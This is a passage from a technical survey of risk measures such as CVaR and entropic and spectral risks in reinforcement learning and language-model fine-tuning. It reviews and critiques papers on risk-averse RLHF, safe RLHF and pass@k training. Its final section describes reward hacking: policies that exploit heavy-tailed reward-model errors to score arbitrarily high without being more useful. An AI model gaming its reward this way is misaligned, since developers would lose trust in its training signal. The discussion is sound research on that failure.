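| Entropic, γ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Entropic, γ = 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

Memory gives no advantage under entropic risk, as the theory predicts. Most of its advantage under mean-variance arises because the full variance penalises unusually low losses. Under the truncated quadratic, always gambling has a risk of 1.46.

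Neural networks trained for CVaR_0.25 with three different algorithms also reached 1.75. Their risk levelled off at that of a Markov policy after about 2,000 steps and reached the optimum after about 8,000, which fits the two valleys in the table. These experiments confirm that the reduction works, but the problem is too small to show much about how it scales.

### Regret for recursive OCEs

Xu and colleagues study recursive OCEs when the agent has to explore. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts, works backwards using the OCE in place of the expectation, and subtracts a bonus from the estimated risk of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to φ evaluated at the number of remaining steps, so it is larger for a more risk-averse agent, whose estimates are less certain.

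With losses between 0 and 1 at each step and S states, the regret for recursive CVaR_α with α up to 0.38 is at most of order

α^(−(T+1)/2) · √(S·N·K),

while no algorithm can guarantee less than order T√(NTK/α). The two bounds agree on the growth with the number of episodes and actions. They differ by a factor of √S in the number of states and exponentially in the number of steps. For α = 0.05 and ten steps, the first factor in the upper bound is about 14 million.

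Some of that exponential factor is unavoidable. Suppose the agent's choice between two actions matters only after 20 tails in a row, when one action incurs a loss of 1 and the other incurs none. Recursive CVaR_0.5 gives this state full weight, so the wrong choice adds 1 to the risk. But the agent reaches the state only once in about a million episodes, and until it has learned which action is better, its regret can grow by 1 per episode. Under static CVaR_0.5, the same mistake adds only about two millionths. Recursive risk is easier to plan with when the transition probabilities are known, but it can be much harder to learn by exploration.

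For entropic risk, where the two formulations agree, other researchers have proved better bounds by using special properties of the exponential. But Xu and colleagues found that their general algorithm could outperform the specialised algorithms on randomly generated problems.

### When no amount of data is enough

Mortensen and Talebi remove the exploration problem by giving the learner a simulator that can sample the next state from any state–action pair. They study discounted recursive OCEs with an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − β). Their method draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated problem. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs a total of order

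N · H⁴ · φ(H)²/ε²

samples, ignoring logarithms. For CVaR_α this is N·H⁶/(α²ε²), which is H² more than the best specialised result. For entropic risk, φ(H) grows like exp(γH), so the bound is useful only if γ is small compared with 1/H.

The formula is meaningless if φ(H) is infinite, and Mortensen and Talebi prove that no other algorithm can help in that case. Their proof, restated in terms of losses, uses three states. The starting state leads with probability p to a good state, which has no further losses, and otherwise to a bad state, which has a loss of 1 at every step forever. The risk is 0 if p is exactly 1. But if p is even slightly lower and φ is infinite beyond some deviation, the anchor has to be high enough to keep the bad outcome where φ is finite, which raises the risk by an amount that does not shrink to zero as p approaches 1.

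However, the learner cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. About 2,300 samples are not enough for 95 per cent confidence at p = 0.999, and 2.3 million are not enough at p = 0.999999. This bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no fixed sample size works for every problem.

CVaR_α with α > 0, entropic risk with finite γ, and truncated mean-variance all have a finite φ and avoid this problem. The largest possible loss does not, and neither does any mixture that gives it positive weight. The result also applies to static OCEs, because only one step in the example is random. By the theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer, the only coherent, law-invariant and time-consistent criteria are the mean and the largest loss. The result here shows that no algorithm can learn the largest loss with a guaranteed sample size.

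Mortensen and Talebi also state a lower bound for recursive CVaR of order N·H²/(α²ε²), and conclude that 1/α² is the correct dependence on the tail. That dependence seems too pessimistic. With m samples per pair and the optimal values held fixed, the variance argument for ordinary CVaR estimates bounds the error of each one-step CVaR by order H/√(αm). Discounting multiplies this error by at most H, so estimating the optimal values to within ε takes on the order of N·H⁴/(αε²) samples. The paper states its lower bound for estimating values too, but this sample count is smaller when α is well below 1/H², so the bound cannot hold with a constant independent of α. An earlier lower bound for CVaR grows like 1/α, which is consistent with this calculation.

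### Learning from recorded data

In medicine or finance, exploration may be too dangerous, so the learner has only records of past decisions. Wang and colleagues give methods for both static and recursive OCEs in this offline setting. The methods are pessimistic in that they add a penalty to the estimated risk of actions that are rare in the data. The static version includes a budget in the state, as before.

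The guarantees depend on a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. For both formulations, the excess risk after K recorded episodes is of order √(C·S/K), multiplied by a factor that depends on φ and the number of steps. For the static formulation, this factor is T² times the steepest slope of φ, which is 1/α for CVaR_α, exp(γT) for entropic risk and 1 + 2cT for mean-variance. A lower bound depends on C, S and K in the same way. Other versions use linear functions of known features instead of a table of states.

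The static guarantee extends the usual theory for expected loss, but the recursive one cannot be right as stated. In the earlier example of the choice after 20 tails, C = 2 if the recorded policy picked between the two actions at random. Recursive CVaR_0.5 gives the state after 20 tails full weight, but a learner needs about a million episodes to see it once. Each additional tail doubles the number of episodes needed, while the stated bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps. To fix this, C would have to measure coverage under the worst-case transition probabilities instead of the real ones.

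### Static spectral risks

A spectral risk mixes many CVaRs, and each has its own anchor. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, handle all the anchors at once with Pichler's minimisation over convex functions f. For a fixed f, the agent minimises E[f(L)], where L is the total discounted loss. The state needs two additional numbers, the discounted loss so far, y, and the current discount factor, d. Writing V for the lowest expected value of f(L), the Bellman equation is

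V(x, y, d) = min over actions of E[V(x′, y + d·ℓ, βd)],

where x is the current state, x′ the next state and ℓ the loss in this step. At the end, V = f(y). For a single CVaR one additional number is enough, because only the remaining budget divided by d matters.

The state does not grow with the number of CVaRs in the mixture, since they all depend on the same running total. The hard part is the outer search over functions. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best f exists when the spectrum is bounded and some continuity conditions hold. They then restrict the search to finitely many parameters, with an error that the user can set in advance. They apply the theory to an insurer that buys reinsurance each year to reduce its cost of capital. If the reinsurer charges in proportion to expected claims, the best contracts are stop-loss contracts, in which the reinsurer pays the part of the claims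 above a threshold.

The choice of spectrum can change which policy is best. In the two-step example, always gambling scores 1.44 under an equal mix of the mean and CVaR_0.25, while the policy that is best under CVaR_0.25 alone scores 1.47.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future losses in each state, usually through its quantiles. Moghimi and Ku use this to avoid the search over functions. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, learns a policy and its loss distribution with f fixed, then replaces f with the function optimal for that distribution, and repeats. Pichler's work gives a formula for this optimal function.

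With exact calculations, each round lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may not reach the best policy. In the two-step example with CVaR_0.25, if it starts with the policy that always plays safe, the best anchor is 2. No policy has a lower objective at that anchor, so the risk stays at 2. If it starts with the policy that always gambles, the anchor is 1, and the next round finds the optimum of 1.75. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that searching over all the quantiles that define f could guarantee the optimum, but they consider this too much computation.

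The learned distributions also show how the agent's attitude to risk changes during a run. At each state, the level α of each CVaR becomes the probability, from that state, that the total loss will end up in the original tail. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the agent starts with 70 per cent CVaR_0.4 and 30 per cent CVaR_0.8. In the worse of two possible next states, this becomes 73 per cent CVaR_0.5 and 27 per cent CVaR_0.87, so the agent is less risk-averse after bad luck, as in the two-step example. In the better state, it becomes 62.5 per cent CVaR_0.25 and 37.5 per cent CVaR_0.7. These levels describe a policy that the agent has already found, and Moghimi and Ku warn that using them to search for a policy can give wrong answers.

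They compared several agents on simulated trading of an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and on a windy version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Scores in the table are losses, so a negative number is a gain. The ± values are standard deviations across training runs.

| Agent | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR_0.2 | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR_0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | −1.40 ± 0.09 | 1.76 ± 0.27 | −32.7 ± 9.0 | 24.8 ± 23.4 |
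| QR-SRM, mean only | −1.43 ± 0.03 | 1.36 ± 0.09 | −27.4 ± 12.9 | 8.1 ± 17.4 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR_0.2 | −0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | −22.3 ± 12.7 | 13.5 ± 14.5 |
| QR-SRM, half mean, half CVaR_0.2 | −1.11 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.19 | −31.7 ± 11.2 | 2.9 ± 20.6 |
| CVaR_0.2 recalculated at each step | −0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | −18.5 ± 22.1 | 18.8 ± 31.7 |

In trading, the results mostly match the training objectives. Training on CVaR_0.2 greatly reduces the tail loss but also cuts the average gain by more than half, and training on the mixture gives results in between. The method that recalculates CVaR at each step has a slightly lower tail loss than the static method, although in theory it optimises the wrong criterion.

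On Lunar Lander, training on CVaR_0.2 gave a worse CVaR_0.2 than training the same algorithm on the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to CVaR depending only on the tail, so the agent learns little from successful landings. The equal mixture had the best tail result and nearly the best mean, but its advantage over risk-neutral training is only about 1.6 standard errors, because scores vary widely between runs and there were apparently only five runs per agent. The trading results are stronger evidence that the method works. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends the use of static spectral risk measures to actor–critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, for both online and offline learning.

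## Fine-tuning language models with these functionals

Reinforcement learning is also a standard way to train language models. The policy is the model itself, and each action is the next word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that scores the preferred answers higher. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

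E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π and π_ref are the answer probabilities of the trained and reference models, KL is the relative entropy and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In this section r is always a reward, so larger is better, and L = −r is the matching loss.

### The penalised objective as an entropic value

Let Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], and define a new policy π* by π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and what remains is

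β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes out the same calculation. The second term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy and its value is

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

This is the entropic formula with γ = 1/β, applied to rewards instead of losses. It emphasises high values, which is cautious for losses but risk-seeking for rewards. In terms of losses, the lowest penalised loss is the inverted entropic risk. The duality is the same as before, except that training the model now selects the reweighting, and does so to minimise the penalised loss. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) gives both versions, with an optimiser that either minimises or maximises the cost.

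Suppose the reference model answers a maths question correctly 10 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5 the value is 0.25, and π* is correct 45 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the value is 0.77, and π* is almost always correct. If every answer from the reference model instead earned 0.1, the mean reward would be the same, but the value would be 0.1 at any β. Spread in the reference model's rewards raises the value because penalised training can move probability to the better answers. The trained model's rewards still enter the objective as a plain average.

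*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates this value before training, from eight reference answers per question. The logarithm makes the estimate biased. In the example, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight answers are wrong, in which case the estimate is 0 instead of 0.25. The error does limited harm because the method only subtracts the estimate from the rewards, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient on freshly sampled answers.

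The experiments compared the method with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to the average reward of several answers to the same question. On a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 11 hours with the method and 20 with GRPO, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 76.2 per cent, compared with 73.2 for GRPO. The model trained with the method also stayed closer to the reference model.

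### CVaR across prompts and within prompts

Under an average reward, many pleasant answers can offset a few toxic ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes RA-RLHF, the method that introduced CVaR to RLHF in 2024. Each training step generates one answer to each prompt in a batch and updates the model using only the fraction α with the lowest returns. A model trained only on failures from the start would have few good answers to learn from, so early steps use the whole batch and the share shrinks gradually.

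The main tests fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue either film reviews in a positive tone or online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Supervised training only | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
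| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The gain on film reviews is about two standard errors, and the gains on toxicity are clearer. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11. The text became slightly less fluent, though. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the average reward and the perplexity.

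These scores are averages over hard prompts, which differ from the average over a model's worst answers. Suppose an easy prompt earns 5 or 9 with equal probability and a hard one earns 1 or 3. The worst half of all the answers is the 1 and the 3, so the easy prompt doesn't affect training. Taking the worst half separately for each prompt selects the 5 and the 1.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses the second version. Its method maximises the mean reward in the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and over a range of α. The reward includes each answer's share of the relative-entropy penalty. The model takes α as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. A small network predicts the CVaR anchor for each prompt and α, so the method doesn't need to sort a batch to find the tail. Liu, Wu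 and colleagues say that RA-RLHF also uses the per-prompt objective, but RA-RLHF selects its tail from a batch of different prompts.

Most of their results come from Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, though they also tested models with 2.8 and 8 billion. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. On a task of avoiding 19 kinds of harm, the mean rewards in the worst fraction α were:

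| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches four separately trained ones, but so does the single model trained at α = 0.1. That model scores at most 0.06 below the adjustable one, well within the standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs. On this task, training for more caution lowers scores at the milder levels by almost nothing, so there is little trade-off to manage by adjusting α. The gap is wider for film reviews at α = 0.8, where the adjustable model scores 0.90 and the one trained at α = 0.1 scores 0.79, but the difference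 is still less than one standard error.

### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

Another approach keeps helpfulness and harm apart. Safe RLHF, an existing method, trains a cost model to score harm and maximises the penalised reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace this limit with a comparison between the cost distributions of the new model and the reference model. Writing q_new and q_ref for their quantile functions, the constraint is

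G = ∫ s(u) · max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where s weights the quantiles and κ is the required improvement. The idea comes from first-order stochastic dominance, which holds when q_new is nowhere above q_ref, so that no monotone, law-invariant functional can rank the new model as riskier.

Chittepu and colleagues describe the constraint as universal control over spectral risks, but G counts only the quantiles where the new model improves. Let H be the same integral with q_new and q_ref swapped, so that it counts the quantiles where the new model gets worse. They show that the spectral risk falls by G − H, so a large G does not guarantee a lower risk unless H is smaller than G.

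Models A and B show how this can fail. Let B be the reference, A the new model and s(u) = 2u. A improves on B's five smallest losses, so G = 0.28, but does worse on the two largest, so H = 0.74. The change satisfies a constraint with κ = 0.2, although it raises the spectral risk from 2.50 to 2.96. A would still satisfy the constraint if the loss of 6 were 600.

The paper's formal result includes the condition on H, and Chittepu and colleagues expect H to approach zero as training converges. Requiring G − H ≥ κ would directly guarantee the improvement for the chosen spectrum. No spectral risk rises if CVaR_α does not rise at any α, because every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs. Full dominance, with H equal to zero under equal weights, also ensures this but is stricter than necessary. For example, replacing two equally likely losses of 0 and 3 with losses of 1 and 1 lowers every spectral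 risk, even though the smaller loss rises.

The published gradient estimator also omits a division by the density of costs. When training shifts probability, a quantile moves by the change in the probability below it, divided by the density at that point. Since densities are usually low in the tail, omitting the division gives tail quantiles less influence than the chosen spectrum specifies.

The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with reward and cost models fitted to BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model rated 55 per cent of the reference model's answers as safe, and 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's. A second test used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two answers was less harmful. The table compares each weighting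 with Safe RLHF over three runs, with the weightings translated into this report's notation:

| Weighting | Safe answers | Reduction in weighted risk | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% / 40% |
| VaR_0.1, smoothed | 88% ± 10 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR_0.1 | 97% ± 0 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 29% / 25% |
| 2u | 94% ± 3 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34% / 29% |
| Extremile, r = 3 | 96% ± 1 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30% / 21% |
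| Exponential, k = 3 | 96% ± 1 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28% / 20% |
| Wang's distortion | 96% ± 0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 25% / 26% |

The scale of the risk reductions differs between rows, so only their signs and error bars are comparable. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their models consistently give safe answers more often than Safe RLHF, but the equal and VaR weightings do so less often. CVaR_0.1 shows the clearest gain in the tail, but its average cost is higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers are less helpful. The VaR and 2u weightings are also less helpful. The extremile and exponential weightings are about as helpful as Safe RLHF and have the best ratios of wins to losses on HarmBench, which makes them the most promising of the seven.

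Every weighting reduced its own weighted risk relative to the reference model, so the failure in the example did not occur here. The comparison with Safe RLHF is harder to interpret because the two methods also used different training algorithms, so the equal weighting is a better baseline for judging what the tail weights add.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

For problems with checkable answers, a user can sample many attempts and keep one that passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@32 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem 30 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 0.3 but a pass@32 above 0.9999.

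Pass@k is the expected largest reward in k draws, so it is an extremile applied to rewards. In terms of losses, it puts more weight on the smaller ones, the opposite of a spectral risk measure. Ordinary training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, because it concentrates probability on solutions that were already likely and the model stops producing others.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by maximising, for each question,

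(1/γ) log E_π[exp(γr)], with γ > 0.

This is the same entropic formula as before, but here the expectation is under the model being trained. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes only the factor by which GRPO multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient. GRPO uses the reward minus its average, in the version without rescaling. RS-GRPO uses

(1/γ) · (exp(γr)/E_π[exp(γr)] − 1),

with sample averages in place of the expectation.

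At γ = 2, if one of 16 answers is correct, the factor for that answer rises from 0.94 to 2.14. If 15 are correct, the factor for the single wrong answer shrinks from −0.94 to −0.43. The total weight on a question is greatest when 27 per cent of the answers are correct, compared with 50 per cent under GRPO. If all 16 answers are wrong, every factor is zero, so the question still contributes nothing to training.

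With rewards of 0 and 1, the objective for a question that the model solves with probability p is (1/γ) log(1 + p(exp(γ) − 1)). This rises with p, so for any single question the best policy is the same as under ordinary training. But the balance between questions changes. At γ = 2, raising p from 0 to 10 per cent increases the objective over five times as much as raising it from 90 to 100 per cent. The method is therefore averse to leaving some questions unsolved, even though it is risk-seeking towards the answers to any one question.

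With graded rewards, the method can also escape a poor starting point. Jiang and colleagues built a problem with 100 actions, where the best action had a reward of 1, and started the policy near an action with a reward of 0.6. The policy found the best action only when γ was at least 4, and otherwise stayed at 0.6. They also prove that one ordinary gradient step can make the best action less likely, that a large enough γ prevents this, and that raising γ further eventually slows learning.

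They trained five models on mathematics with γ = 2. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32 over six benchmarks, in per cent, for some of these runs:

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
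| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 improved by 3 to 5 points in these runs, with little or no loss in pass@1. The gain came mainly from questions that GRPO never solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 per cent of questions went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3 per cent went the other way. RS-GRPO occasionally failed on a few questions that GRPO always solved.

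Methods designed for pass@k did better than RS-GRPO on that measure. On DeepMath, one of them gave the 7-billion-parameter model a pass@32 of 51.0, but its pass@1 was 26.2, below RS-GRPO's 28.6. RS-GRPO also sometimes left pass@32 lower than it was before training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, pass@32 was 31.0 before training, 25.9 after GRPO and 29.2 after RS-GRPO. Starting with a high γ and lowering it during training did not improve pass@1 over a fixed γ of 2.

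### When the reward model is wrong

The mathematics experiments score answers by checking them, but the experiments on tone and harm depend on a learned reward or cost model. A functional that concentrates on one tail also concentrates on that model's errors in that tail. A risk-seeking functional favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. A risk-averse one puts extra weight on harmless answers that a cost model wrongly flags, and little or none on harmful answers that it fails to flag.

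Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a distribution p that could come from several reward models. They derive two possible replacements for the single score:

- β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which results from averaging over the uncertainty inside the usual objective
- −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], which results from letting an adversary reweight p at a relative-entropy cost

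For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², these are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The first is higher for answers that are harder to score, the opposite of what a developer worried about errors would want.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. At β = 0.1, the optimistic value is 0.98, the mean is 0.80 and the pessimistic value is 0.16. The normal formula, with the variance estimated from the ten scores, gives −0.09, which is lower than every score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this formula for small groups of reward models, because finer features of the distribution are too noisy to estimate, and suggest CVaR when the rewards have heavy tails. Their argument is theoretical. The formula also cannot correct an error that all the reward models share, since they would then agree on the wrong score.

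The relative-entropy penalty can also fail when tails are heavy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. This happens because E_ref[exp(r/β)], and therefore the entropic value, is then infinite for every β.

For example, suppose that under the reference model P(r > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, and that the highest rewards are all errors. A new policy gives an answer with a reward above one million once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise copies the reference model. Its average reward rises by about 2,000 at a relative entropy of only 0.02. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = exp(−t), a policy built the same way, with the same relative entropy, would raise the average reward by only about 0.03. The reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked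 light-tailed, which is reassuring for ordinary RLHF but does not rule out large errors on particular kinds of answer.

There is little direct evidence on how tail-focused training interacts with such errors. On BeaverTails, the same cost model guided training and scored the results, and Liu, Wu and colleagues likewise based their main scores on the task's own reward or cost model. They also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, as a judge. On the harm task, it preferred the adjustable model's answers to the untuned model's in every comparison, so the overall improvement is not just an artefact of the cost model. On the same task, it slightly preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one, choosing their answers in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons.

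A win rate over all answers does not show whether the worst answers improved. Liu, Wu and colleagues propose measuring this by having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores, but they leave this test to future work.
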